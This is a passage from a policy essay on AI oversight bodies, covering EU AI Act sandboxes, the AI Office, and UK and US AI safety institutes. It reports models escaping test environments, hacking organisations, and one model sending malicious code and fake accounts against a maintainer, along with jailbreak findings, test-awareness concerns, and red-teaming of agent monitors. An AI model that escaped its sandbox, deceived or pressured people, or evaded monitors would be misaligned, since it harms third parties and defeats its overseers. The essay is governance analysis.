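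Applications to Norway's sandbox fell from 25 in the first round to 21, then 11, and finally six in early 2023. The largest drop, from 21 to 11, came in the round after Datatilsynet fined Grindr. The fine might have deterred companies, but Datatilsynet said it had publicised that round less widely and described more precisely which projects it wanted. Stenstadvold and colleagues also thought reduced marketing could explain the decline. Some early applicants seem to have misunderstood what the sandbox was for.

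Other evidence suggests that enforcement powers don't deter every firm. Private-sector applications outnumbered public-sector ones in all four Norwegian rounds, by 41 to 22 overall. In 2025 Datatilsynet and Norway's financial regulator, Finanstilsynet, ran a joint sandbox in which banks could explore sharing data to fight financial crime. Finanstilsynet's *Fem prosjekter tas inn i den regulatoriske sandkassen for å utforske datadeling* (2025) reports that the regulators received five applications and accepted them all, so these banks were willing to discuss their legal problems with two enforcement bodies at once.

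The banks had a question that only the authorities could answer, because different laws made conflicting demands on them. Most sandbox participants are in a similar position. They aren't sure what the law requires, they haven't launched the product, and an early answer could save them from building something unlawful. In that position, an authority's power to fine doesn't stop companies from asking for help and may even encourage them to. It's much less clear that they would admit to a breach they knew about in a product they were already selling.

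AI developers bring AISI both kinds of problem. A developer that is unsure how to test a new safeguard resembles a sandbox participant, and would probably still ask for advice if AISI could fine it. A developer that discovers a serious jailbreak a week before launch already knows what is wrong, and admitting it could cost far more than a fine. Experience with sandboxes gives little reason to expect the second developer to confide in AISI, but it suggests measures that might help, such as the ICO's lenient treatment of prompt reports and the FCA's practice of settling the terms before a test begins.

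A sandbox could test the effect of secrecy directly. An authority with more applicants than places could randomly promise half of its participants the kind of secrecy CNIL offers and give the rest the ICO's weaker assurance, then count the previously unknown problems each group volunteered. To learn whether secrecy also attracts companies that would otherwise stay away, it would have to vary the promise in its invitations and see who applied. Either experiment would need dozens of companies, which privacy authorities might find over several years.

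## European AI law: authorities that guide developers and then enforce

Privacy and financial regulators opened their sandboxes by choice, but the European Union's AI Act makes sandboxes compulsory. Under Article 57 of the act, every member state must have at least one AI sandbox running by 2 August 2027, either its own or one it shares with other countries. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the original deadline by a year.

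The authorities that run these sandboxes can be the same ones that enforce the act. Article 57 doesn't require them to keep separate staff, files or managers for the two jobs. It does specify what a company gains by following the advice and how later authorities must treat the results.

### From the sandbox plan to the exit report

A company and the authority first agree on a plan. According to the amended text in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*, the plan covers the development, training and testing of an AI system for a limited time before it goes on the market, sometimes in real-world conditions. The European Commission added detailed rules on 10 November 2026. Europalov's *KI-forordningen* (2026), a Norwegian page that reproduces the Commission's reasons for those rules, states that authorities should look for projects that raise unsettled legal questions. Small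 companies normally pay nothing, and authorities may charge larger ones no more than the service costs.

During the tests, the authority explains what the act requires and helps the company identify risks to health, safety and fundamental rights and check whether its countermeasures work. Some of this advice will shape the finished product. If a serious risk appears and nothing can reduce it enough, the authority can suspend or permanently end the tests, and must inform the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees the most powerful AI models.

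When the company leaves, the authority gives it an exit report on the activities, the results and what everyone learned. The company can also ask for written proof of the activities it completed successfully. It may use both documents to show that it complies with the act. Article 57 requires two kinds of judge to take the documents "positively into account" to speed up certification to a reasonable extent: market surveillance authorities, which police products on sale, and notified bodies, which certify some products before sale.

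That instruction is odd because an exit report could describe tests that went badly. It makes most sense as a rule against repeating work that another authority has already done properly. In its reasons, the Commission also limits the report's weight. Leaving a sandbox is not an approval, and it gives no presumption of conformity, which would require others to assume that the product is lawful until someone shows otherwise.

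The report can be published only if the company and the authority both agree, and even the Commission needs the company's consent to read it. However, authorities must publish annual reports on their sandboxes, which cover any incidents, or summaries of those reports.

Companies are protected from fines under the AI Act if they keep to the plan and the terms of participation and follow the authority's guidance in good faith. This is a firmer promise than the British privacy regulator's assurance that enforcement is unlikely. The protection can extend to other laws if the authorities responsible for them were actively involved in supervising the system and gave guidance on how to comply.

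The company must still pay for any damage its experiments do to other people, and the authorities keep all their powers to order corrections. But Article 57 requires them to use their discretion "with the objective of supporting innovation". An official deciding whether to stop a test therefore has a legal duty to consider the company's progress, which is a mild form of what accountants call the advocacy threat.

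### A hiring tool that discriminates

Suppose a start-up enters a national sandbox in the autumn of 2027 with a tool that ranks job applicants. It has built the tool on another company's AI model. The authority advises it to compare the scores of men and women with similar qualifications. The start-up finds a gap and closes it by retraining the tool. It leaves with a favourable exit report and launches in early 2028, a few weeks after the act's main duties for hiring tools take effect on 2 December 2027. That summer, an employer notices that the tool marks down applicants over 50.

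The market surveillance authority can order the start-up to correct the tool or take it off the market. Article 57 does not remove that power, even if the start-up followed all the advice it received. But the same authority may have run the sandbox, where the advice overlooked age. If so, its officials would have to accept that they had missed something in order to require the correction, which is the self-review threat.

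Whether the authority could also fine the start-up is less clear, because Article 57 doesn't say how long the protection lasts. It may cover only what happens in the sandbox, since the conditions refer to the sandbox plan, or it may also cover a launched product that the company built as the authority advised. One good argument for the broader reading is that most of the act's duties begin when a product goes on sale, so protection that ended when the product left the sandbox would prevent few fines. The argument against it is that a company could keep selling a harmful product for years without risking a fine. A reasonable compromise would protect the start-up only until it learned of the fault.

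| Who acts on the age bias | What it may order | Can it fine the start-up? |
|---|---|---|
| Market surveillance authority | Correction, withdrawal or recall of the tool | No, if the protection continues after launch |
| Data protection authority | Changes to the use of applicants' data, or a ban | No, if it supervised the tool in the sandbox and gave guidance, and the protection continues |
| Equality body | Whatever national law allows | The same conditions apply, if national law lets it fine at all |
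| Civil court | Compensation for rejected applicants | It awards damages, which the protection doesn't cover |

The start-up's time in the sandbox does not protect the employers who used the tool, because the protection covers only companies that develop AI systems. The start-up's participation therefore does not affect an applicant's age discrimination lawsuit against an employer.

The exit report won't help the start-up much at launch. Among the uses that the act lists as high-risk, only biometric systems currently need an outside certifier, so the start-up assesses its own hiring tool and has no certification to speed up. The report is more useful afterwards, as evidence that the start-up was careful. But if it records that the start-up skipped a check for age bias that the officials recommended, it could be used against the start-up, which could no longer claim to have followed the guidance.

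### Can one authority's advice stop another's fine?

Protection under other laws may matter more to a start-up than protection under the AI Act. The AI Act caps fines for breaches of this kind at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, and for a small company the lower figure applies. A start-up with a turnover of €2 million could therefore be fined at most €60,000. The GDPR makes no such allowance for small companies, so its limit would be €20 million. No authority would fine so small a company that much, but a fine of several hundred thousand euros would be possible.

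The act's text is inconsistent about whether it can stop a GDPR fine. Under Article 2, the act does not affect the GDPR, apart from two provisions on the use of personal data, and Article 57 isn't one of them. Yet Article 57 rules out fines under another law once the authority responsible for that law has supervised the system and given guidance. A start-up could therefore cite Article 57 against a privacy regulator that relies on Article 2. The start-up probably has the better case, because Article 57 deals specifically with fines after a sandbox and would have very little effect if Article 2 overrode it.

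The start-up would still have to show that the privacy regulator was "actively involved". Article 57 obliges the authority in charge of a sandbox to bring in the privacy regulator when a project uses personal data, but the regulator's official could attend the meetings without offering advice, and the regulator would then keep its power to fine. The rule therefore gives privacy regulators a reason to say as little as possible in the sandbox, where companies most need to know their views.

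A harder case arises when several countries' authorities disagree. In the dispute over Facebook's advertising, a board of national privacy authorities overruled the Irish regulator and required a larger fine. Suppose the Irish regulator had instead guided Facebook through an AI sandbox. Under Article 57, no fines may follow "regarding that law", and this isn't limited to fines from the authority that gave the advice. If the article is read literally, one country's advice could prevent a fine that all the others wanted. Companies could then depend on the protection, but other countries' authorities could no longer require a larger fine, as they did in Facebook's case.

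The dispute over other authorities' influence continued while the Commission drafted its detailed rules. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2026), which oversees the EU's own institutions, submitted formal comments on the draft in March. The draft's introduction, reproduced by the Italian website Astrid, said that a data protection authority should supervise any use of personal data in a sandbox. The corresponding paragraph of the final version adds that authorities protecting fundamental rights should also take part, where appropriate, if a project falls within their remit. In the hiring example, an equality body might therefore have taken part and asked about age.

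### Supervision or conversation

People also disagree about what a sandbox involves. In some existing sandboxes, the authority answers legal questions and nobody tests anything. *AI regulatory sandboxes*, a description of the AI Act's version by the German network regulator Bundesnetzagentur, allows for something similar. It describes authorities guiding businesses through new and complex legal questions, with tests in real-world conditions as a possibility. A start-up could complete such a sandbox without any official examining its software.

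Article 57 lists guidance, supervision and support together without specifying how much of each a sandbox needs. Supervision benefits a company more, because the authority for another law can protect it from fines only if that authority helped supervise the system. Supervision is also riskier for the authority, which will find it hard to explain later if it watched the tests and missed a fault. If the authority only discusses the system with the company, it has less to defend, but its exit report provides little evidence about whether the system is safe. A market surveillance authority would be right to give such a report very little weight.

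The Commission leans towards supervision. The reasons reproduced by Europalov describe guidance, advice and supervision as typically an exercise of public powers rather than a commercial service. This classification has a practical purpose, because EU state aid rules restrict the help governments can give individual companies. But it also means an official who advises a start-up is already acting as a public authority.

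The AI Act lets member states choose the authority, provided it is competent under the act, and their choice affects how the advising and judging roles mix. In several countries, the data protection authority has the most experience with sandboxes, and it may notice a threat to job applicants' rights sooner than a product-safety inspector would. A market surveillance authority will have to apply the act to finished products, so its advice is the best guide to what it will later accept. Either one both advises developers and judges them. A ministry or innovation agency would have less of a conflict, but companies would value its advice less because it couldn't tell them how an enforcer would decide.

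Whether an authority in a smaller country can both guide developers and enforce the law may depend on its skills and money. EP Think Tank's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's researchers, cites a World Bank warning that extra administration and a lack of resources could outweigh a sandbox's benefits. If a sandbox in one country protects a company from fines across the EU, companies will also look for the most generous authority. The Commission's selection criteria and common templates from the European Artificial Intelligence Board, a body of national representatives, should reduce the differences between countries, but they can't help an understaffed authority find more faults.

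On 4 December 2026, member states also agreed on principles for regulatory sandboxes in every field. The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026) reports that these sandboxes allow temporary exemptions from specific legal requirements. Article 57 gives companies less than that, because it waives fines but not the requirement to obey the act, which the authority can still enforce in other ways.

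### Why certifiers may not sell advice

Private certifiers, which the act calls notified bodies, may not both guide developers and judge them, as the authorities do. Under Article 31, in the version on the European Commission's help site for the act, neither a notified body nor its senior managers and assessors may be directly involved in designing, developing, marketing or using high-risk AI systems. They also may not do anything that might conflict with their independence of judgement, particularly consultancy. A certifier that advised the start-up to test for age bias, and later certified the tool, could lose its right to certify.

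Money explains much of the difference. Companies normally choose and pay their notified body, so one that also sold advice would have two incomes to protect. A public authority that runs a sandbox can't make a profit from it. Evidence from Gujarat's pollution auditors and American accounting suggests lawmakers were right to worry about who pays the assessor.

A second reason is that companies can easily replace a certifier's advice but not an authority's. If a certifier may not tell a start-up how to test a hiring tool, hundreds of consultants can. But only the authority can say how it will interpret an unclear rule. If its officials were banned from giving advice, companies would have to guess, and small ones are least able to afford lawyers to help them.

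An authority's judgement can be at least as forceful as a certifier's. Supporters of the distinction might point out that a company can't sell some products without a certificate, whereas an exit report doesn't authorise anything, but a market surveillance authority can take a product off sale across a whole country. Officials can also be reluctant to criticise their own advice even if nobody paid for it. The law does almost nothing about this reluctance in authorities, although it deals thoroughly with certifiers' financial conflicts of interest.

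Sandboxes also show that a certifier can learn about a system without giving advice. The Commission encourages authorities to involve notified bodies where appropriate, so that these certifiers know early what happened in the tests, as long as this doesn't compromise their certification work. A certifier that watches the start-up's tests without advising would learn where the tool is weak and have no fixes of its own to defend. Authorities could likewise have the official who may later investigate the product sit in on the tests while someone else gives the advice. Companies might be less open with an investigator in the room, but Article 57 already lets the authority investigate them afterwards.

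### The AI Office's many jobs

The AI Office combines more roles than any national authority. It organised the code of practice for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Independent experts drafted the code with input from the companies it would apply to, and the Commission published it in July 2025. The code gives developers a practical way to meet the act's duties on transparency, copyright and managing serious risks. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has also been able to enforce those duties by evaluating models and fining developers up to 3% of their yearly sales.

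Helping to write general guidance creates less of a conflict than repairing one company's safeguard, because every developer gets the same advice. But under the Digital Omnibus, the Commission must also assess whether the code covers the act's duties for model developers, and publish the result. According to the amendments, the code has limited legal effect and gives no presumption of conformity, although developers may rely on a code that the Commission has found adequate. If a developer follows the code and something goes badly wrong, the AI Office will have to decide whether the developer was at fault or the code was inadequate.

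The Digital Omnibus added three more roles for AI systems, the products that companies build on models. The AI Office alone now enforces the act against systems whose developer also made the underlying model, with exceptions for areas such as law enforcement, and against AI on the largest online platforms and search engines. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*, this has applied since 2 August 2026. If OpenAI sold a hiring tool that used its own model, the AI Office would replace the national market surveillance authority in the earlier example.

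The law now also allows the AI Office to open an EU-level sandbox for the same systems, but does not require it to and sets no date. CMS reported that the original proposal had the AI Office running one from 2028. Small and medium-sized companies are to get priority, but this may not help many of them, because few train general-purpose models and none runs one of the largest platforms. The most likely participants are therefore big developers, which the AI Office could advise in the sandbox, protect from fines and later investigate.

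The introduction to the European Union's amendments says that information an authority obtains under the AI Act can be used to enforce the EU's law on online platforms only if the company agrees, and vice versa. Article 57 sets no such limit on using information from a sandbox in an investigation under the AI Act itself, so what a developer admits in a sandbox is better protected from officials enforcing the platform law than from the AI Office's own investigators.

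The AI Office is also responsible for certifying the few systems under its control that need outside certification. The Commission must delegate this work to notified bodies, which act on its behalf and which it can dismiss immediately if they do poor work. The developer pays the notified body directly but cannot appoint or dismiss it. Gujarat's reformed audits were similar, except that a central pool paid the auditors.

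When the AI Office suspects that a system breaks the law, it can escalate in steps, much like Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid. It may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the company, which can offer commitments to fix the problem. If the AI Office accepts them, they become binding and the case closes. If not, it can order changes, impose a fine or take the system off the market. It can also charge a company that ignores its orders up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day of delay. For a company with turnover of €10 billion a year, or about €27 million a day, the limit would be about €1.4 million a day.

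When the AI Office accepts a company's commitment, it makes a judgement that it may later have to defend. It can reopen the case if the facts change, the company breaks its promise or the company supplied incomplete or misleading information. This gives companies a good reason to be honest. But these grounds don't include cases where the company kept its promise and the AI Office was wrong to think the promise was enough.

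### The first cases

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic said that Claude had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the resulting inquiries in October as the first test of the AI Office's enforcement of the act. Both companies are American, but the act applies to anyone who places a model on the EU market, wherever they are based (consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

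In early December, Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could begin that month or slip to January. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, quotes a Commission spokesperson as saying that the Commission had so far only requested information and was assessing the replies. Its questions included whether the incidents had affected any organisations in the EU.

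The act exempts research, and both incidents happened during testing, so it may not apply to them. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the companies might still have failed to assess the risks of their internal research properly. Lawyers had already disputed how far the act reaches by the time the inquiries became public, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). If the exemption covers such tests, the AI Office can spend years advising on safe development and still be unable to punish a dangerous test.

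In the meantime, the AI Office has to keep helping developers. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that at a meeting on 16 November, the office updated the act's advisory forum on both its enforcement and its innovation work. A developer facing an investigation will presumably be more careful about what it tells officials who want to discuss good practice. But a formal request for information may also make a developer much more interested in what those officials consider good practice.

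Companies can ask the Court of Justice of the European Union to review a fine, but a company that is treated leniently has no reason to. The Digital Omnibus gives national authorities a way to object in cases about AI systems, though not in cases about the models themselves. An authority with good grounds to suspect a breach can ask the AI Office to act, and the AI Office must say within four months whether it will and give its reasons if it won't.

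## Government AI institutes: can a tester that depends on voluntary access pass judgement?

The EU's AI Office can demand information from a developer and fine one that refuses. Britain's AISI and America's CAISI can do neither, so they can examine an unreleased model only if its developer agrees.

*AI safety*, a briefing for members of the House of Commons (Rough, 2026), describes AISI's primary role as testing new models before and after release. No British law makes developers take part. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the companies that develop the most powerful models, but the government has not introduced them. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 gave the government a power to make AI safety regulations, aimed mainly at illegal AI-generated content, but it had not used that power by October.

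### From access to retest

AISI's work with a developer starts with a voluntary agreement. The memorandum the government signed with OpenAI in July 2025, for example, has no legal force. The developer then lets AISI use the model before release, and may also provide access that customers don't get, such as a version with the safeguards switched off. Testers need that version to learn what the model can do, and a version with the safeguards on to learn how hard they are to bypass.

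AISI described four methods in a 2024 account of its approach. Automated question sets give a quick measure of what a model knows. In red-teaming, experts try to make the model misbehave. Uplift studies compare what people can do with and without the model's help. Agent tests check what the model can do by itself when it has tools and can take many steps.

AISI reports its findings to the developer in private, the developer makes repairs, and AISI tests again if there is time before the launch. Sometimes there isn't, as with GPT-5.5, whose final safeguards AISI could not verify. The repairs can be substantial. In its account of working with the two institutes, Anthropic says a universal jailbreak led it to restructure its safeguards instead of fixing a single flaw. OpenAI changed its biological safeguards in 2025 after more than a dozen reports of flaws.

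AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, also measures how much safeguards improved between two models released six months apart. AISI's experts needed about ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse on the first model and more than seven hours on the second, roughly 40 times as long. The report doesn't name the models, so readers can't tell whether AISI was testing safeguards on the second model that it had helped to strengthen.

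### Who decides what the public learns

Many of AISI's findings first appear in the system card, which the developer writes, while AISI decides what to put in its own reports. Under its 2024 approach, AISI keeps its methods confidential so that nobody can prepare a model for the tests. It publishes only some results and leaves out anything commercially sensitive or important to national security. These reasons are sensible, but readers can't tell how much AISI left out or whether the omitted findings were worse. The detailed terms of access are generally not public either, so outsiders can't check whether a developer may delay or block a finding.

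Ministers have some control too. UK AISI describes itself as a research organisation within a government department, and ministers sometimes announce its work themselves.

An institute may also hold back a finding for good motives. Suppose that each model AISI tests before release leads to the repair of ten serious flaws. Suppose also that publishing an embarrassing finding carries a 25% chance that the developer will withhold its next four models. The expected cost of publishing is then

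0.25 × 4 × 10 = 10 flaws that nobody repairs.

A director who thought that publishing would do less good than repairing ten flaws would keep quiet for the sake of safety. This makes the intimidation threat hard to detect, because the developer never has to threaten anyone and the director does not have to feel afraid. If the institute had a legal right to test the next four models, publishing would not put its access to them at risk.

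### The White House request

AISI's best-documented loss of access had no apparent connection with its findings. It followed a White House request that developers let American agencies review new models first. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, relays Politico's report of 24 September that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and went to OpenAI and Anthropic. A senior official told Politico that the developers were American companies and that the government wanted to secure American systems before partners got the models.

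Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from AISI, saying the model was available only to a set of American organisations. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

The Trump administration then reversed the request, the Telegraph reported on 11 October (summarised in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026). The usual figure for the interruption, 17 days, is the time between the two press reports. AISI may have been without some models for longer, because Anthropic had held back Mythos 5.1 before the first report.

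The next day, Britain's AI minister told Parliament that the government had worked with developers and the US government "to retain access" for AISI (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). This work ranged from the King's gathering of AI developers at Dumfries House in Scotland to talks at the United Nations in New York. Narayan said that AISI was now testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Politico's report concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, so this example is little evidence of how fully those two had resumed cooperation.

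Putting advisers and judges in separate bodies would not have helped, because a British judging body that relied on voluntary access would have lost the same models on the same day. Ministers also had to ask Washington for a favour to get access back, and they may have to ask again. This matters for AISI's independence because it gives ministers a reason to prefer that AISI not embarrass an American company just before the next request. There is no sign that anyone has put such pressure on AISI, but a tester with a legal right of access would be less exposed to it.

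AISI can judge open-weight models as harshly as it likes, because anyone can download and test them without asking the developer. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee notes that Chinese developers are releasing more of these models. But AISI's advice on them is less useful, because a fix can't reach the copies that people have already downloaded.

### What the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would add

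The British government has since sought some compulsory powers, though not for AISI. Its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill is meant to protect essential services such as hospitals, energy and drinking water. On 12 October Narayan said the government was considering how the bill could deal with AI-driven cyberattacks and AI systems that escape human control, for instance by having organisations report near misses.

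A week later the government tabled an amendment. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment is meant to help the government understand how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. Secondary legislation and a consultation with industry would follow.

Smith (2026) reads the amendment much more broadly in the opinion article *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*. On this reading, the government could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their platforms, require them to test their models and penalise those that refused. It would reach them through their customers, because if an energy company or a data centre used a model, the model and its developer could both come under the law as a critical supplier.

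The main users of these powers would be ministers and the regulators that already supervise essential services, such as Ofgem for energy. AISI is not one of those regulators. A month after the government tabled the amendment, the committee still described AISI as "not a regulator" and listed the lack of statutory powers over model access among the gaps in British law. The House of Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). The bill was still going through Parliament at the end of that month.

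AISI's position could change in practice even if the law never mentions it. An energy regulator that ordered a test of a frontier model would have hardly any staff able to run it, and would probably ask AISI. The same engineers might then test a developer's models by invitation and, a few months later, under compulsion. A developer that expected this would be more careful about what it told AISI during the voluntary test. American workplace safety law addresses a similar problem by keeping the consultant's file from inspectors except in listed circumstances. The secondary legislation could do the same for what AISI learns in voluntary tests.

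Smith objects that regulation would make developers slower to release models in Britain. The article cites research from the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the US, and 11% in the EU. The higher European figure fits the objection, since the EU regulates AI more heavily. But companies delay releases for many reasons, including privacy law and language support, and the figures don't isolate the effect of requiring developers to let officials test their models.

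### CAISI's two kinds of finding

CAISI has been both adviser and judge since it was called the US AI Safety Institute. In August 2024 it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. It also planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to both companies.

In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute CAISI and changed its mandate. The small organisation now tests American developers, helps them and defends them abroad. It is the industry's main point of contact in the government for testing and joint research. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of abilities that may threaten national security, such as hacking or helping to make biological weapons. It also assesses foreign AI systems and represents American interests against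 foreign regulation that the government considers burdensome.

Two of CAISI's projects in 2025 had very different outcomes for the companies involved. In one, CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. The flaws could have let a skilled attacker take over a user's session, and CAISI's attack worked about half the time. CAISI told OpenAI, which fixed the flaws within one business day and later described the episode in an account of its work with the institutes.

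The other was a public comparison of American models with those of the Chinese company DeepSeek. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Lutnick said the results showed that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. CAISI did not need DeepSeek's cooperation because the company publishes its models' weights.

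CAISI may be gentler with American companies because it needs their cooperation, but its mandate may explain the difference just as well, since it treats foreign systems as a subject for assessment and American developers as partners. Part of the difference also has an innocent explanation, which is that testers normally keep an exploitable flaw secret until the company has fixed it, whereas publishing a compliance rate gives attackers very little. It would be fairer to compare how CAISI reports the same kind of result for both countries' models. The DeepSeek study did include American models, but as the standard that DeepSeek failed to meet.

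### Eighteen days in June

CAISI seems to have contributed little to the most forceful American judgement on an AI model so far. On 12 June 2026 Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief executive that the company needed a licence to provide its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models to any foreign person. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) says this included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by shutting both models down for everyone. Public access to Fable 5 returned on 30 June.

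The order reportedly came after security researchers at Amazon found a way around the models' safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the findings to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and Lutnick's letter went out within about a day. Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the national security concern. Rasser writes that it remains unclear whether any third party had validated Amazon's claims. CAISI was the obvious candidate to validate them, since it is part of the department that sent the letter, but no step in the reported sequence relied on its testing.

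The legal basis was also uncertain. The government relied on export control law, and lawyers disagree about whether a foreigner who uses a model on an American server receives an export. An Anthropic customer sued on 23 June, arguing that the order exceeded the government's powers.

AISI had reportedly got around the same models' safeguards before launch, but the models went offline only after Amazon's researchers did so too. Amazon's discovery may have been more serious. But Amazon's chief executive could also reach a cabinet member with the means to act, whereas AISI reported to a company that was free to disagree.

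Rasser wants Congress to create an agency to review the security of frontier models, with legal powers for emergencies, protection against capture and eventually mutual recognition with allies' agencies. Rasser answers the fear that industry would capture such an agency by arguing that a system is already captured if one company's unvalidated claims can shut down another's product. This is a strong argument for having somebody check the claims, but neither it nor the plan for a body modelled on FINRA settles whether the checkers should also help developers fix problems.

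### When the tester's own test goes wrong

In July 2026, during an AISI test, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. AISI then investigated the incident. This was an unusual self-review problem because AISI had to judge its own conduct, not just its advice.

*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which AISI published in October, reported that no harm had resulted. AISI staff had also replayed the scenario to find out why the model attacked. Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks, although the model often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less and more often said that they were being tested.

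Anthropic published its own report that month, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, and called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". The test had run with internet access enabled and the model's cyber safeguards turned off.

AISI is in a much better position to judge why the model attacked, a scientific question its testers are trained to answer, than why the model was able to reach a real project, which is a question about AISI's own precautions. This gives AISI a reason to concentrate on the model, while the developer has a reason to concentrate on the test. Their opposing incentives give the public some protection, much as opposed advocates do in Dewatripont and Tirole's theory. Anthropic's harsh description of its own model is also more believable because it went against the company's interest.

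But AISI and Anthropic also share some interests. Both would like the incident to have been harmless and want to keep working together. The project's maintainer or an outside investigator would be a better witness than either of them on whether anyone was harmed.

The result about newer models also shows why a second opinion would be useful. A model that attacks less may have become either safer or better at noticing tests. The developer would prefer the first explanation, and so might an evaluator that had recently caused an incident.

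In American aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes separately from the regulator, the FAA, so it can criticise the FAA's own rules and inspections. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) lists AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre among the bodies planning how Britain should respond when AI agents cause serious harm. The plan could have another body lead the investigation when AISI tested the agent involved. The National Cyber Security Centre has the technical skill to do this, though it too is part of the government and would need access to AISI's logs and the developer's.

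### Staff who move between institutes and developers

AISI has more than 100 technical specialists, by Narayan's count. Like AISI, the American institute has recruited leaders who once worked for developers. In 2024 it made Paul Christiano its head of AI safety. He had earlier led OpenAI's research on getting language models to do what people intend. Developers pay more than governments, so a tester's next employer may well be a company whose model they have just tested.

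American law is fairly strict about this. Federal officials may not work on matters that affect their own financial interests, or those of a company they are negotiating with for a job. Ethics rules normally bar new officials from specific matters involving a former employer for a year, unless their agency makes an exception. After leaving, officials may never represent a company to the government on a specific dispute or contract that they worked on personally and substantially, though they may still advise the company behind the scenes.

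British civil servants are subject to the Business Appointment Rules. For up to two years after leaving, they may need approval to take an outside job, and the government can make them wait before starting or forbid them to lobby their old colleagues.

These rules mainly address self-interest and the misuse of contacts. They do less about familiarity, because an engineer who spent five years at OpenAI will still share many of its assumptions after a year away from its business. The prospect of a job can also affect the finding and reporting rates differently. A tester who hopes to join a developer has a strong reason to impress it by finding difficult flaws, but less reason to write a public verdict that embarrasses it.

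The study of American bank supervisors found no evidence that examiners were lenient because they hoped for jobs at the banks. This is only mildly reassuring, because an examiner who offended one bank could apply to hundreds of others, while a specialist in frontier models has only a handful of possible employers.

Longer waiting periods would reduce the temptation but also drive away recruits AISI badly needs. A narrower rule would deter fewer of them. AISI could let recruits from a developer advise on that developer's models, where their knowledge is most useful, but keep them out of its verdicts on those models for several years.

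### Judgement without sanctions

AISI and CAISI can't punish anyone, but other people act on their findings. Lutnick used CAISI's figures to warn people against using DeepSeek. Developers publish AISI's results in their system cards, where customers and journalists read them, and would have little reason to do so if nobody cared about those results.

However, developers can launch models regardless of AISI's test results, as Anthropic reportedly did with Fable 5 and Mythos. It is also hard to tell whether customers buy differently because of these results, which usually appear among many pages of other tests.

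The institutes do judge, but the force of their judgements depends on who receives them. A minister with emergency powers could use a finding to take a model offline within a day, but if the minister ignores it, it is little more than advice. The institutes' dual role is therefore less stable than it looks. If Parliament gives ministers and regulators the powers in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, AISI's reports will carry more force even if its work stays the same. Developers will notice, and they may start to treat a friendly tester as a possible witness against them. What AISI may pass on, and to whom, should be settled before ministers first use such a power.

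AISI could improve matters without legislation by publishing a short notice whenever a leading model launches. Its director, Henry de Zoete, publicly acknowledged that the institute lacked access to Anthropic's model in September, and the notice would make such disclosure routine. It would give the dates on which AISI had access, whether it tested the final safeguards and whether any serious finding remained unfixed. If AISI set the format in advance, readers would notice omissions, and a developer that refused access would at least have to explain why to its customers. But a developer might also refuse more often if it disliked the notice more than it valued AISI's help.

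## Private evaluators: can a firm judge a developer that pays it or lets it in?

Private evaluators need a developer's permission to test an unreleased model, just as AISI and CAISI do, and some also need the developer's money. METR, Apollo Research and the consulting company Accenture all test frontier models but depend on developers in different ways.

### How three evaluators earn their living

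METR, the non-profit that reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report, is funded mainly by donations. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months. As a practice, it has refused payment from developers for evaluations, although they have given it free use of their models and computing credits. A developer that disliked a verdict could therefore end METR's access, but this would hardly affect METR's income.

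METR also helps developers find weaknesses. In March 2026 it published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its staff attacked the systems Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents inside the company. The attacks exposed several new vulnerabilities. METR and Redwood Research reported on a similar exercise at OpenAI in October. Between the two reports, METR evaluated new models from both companies before release.

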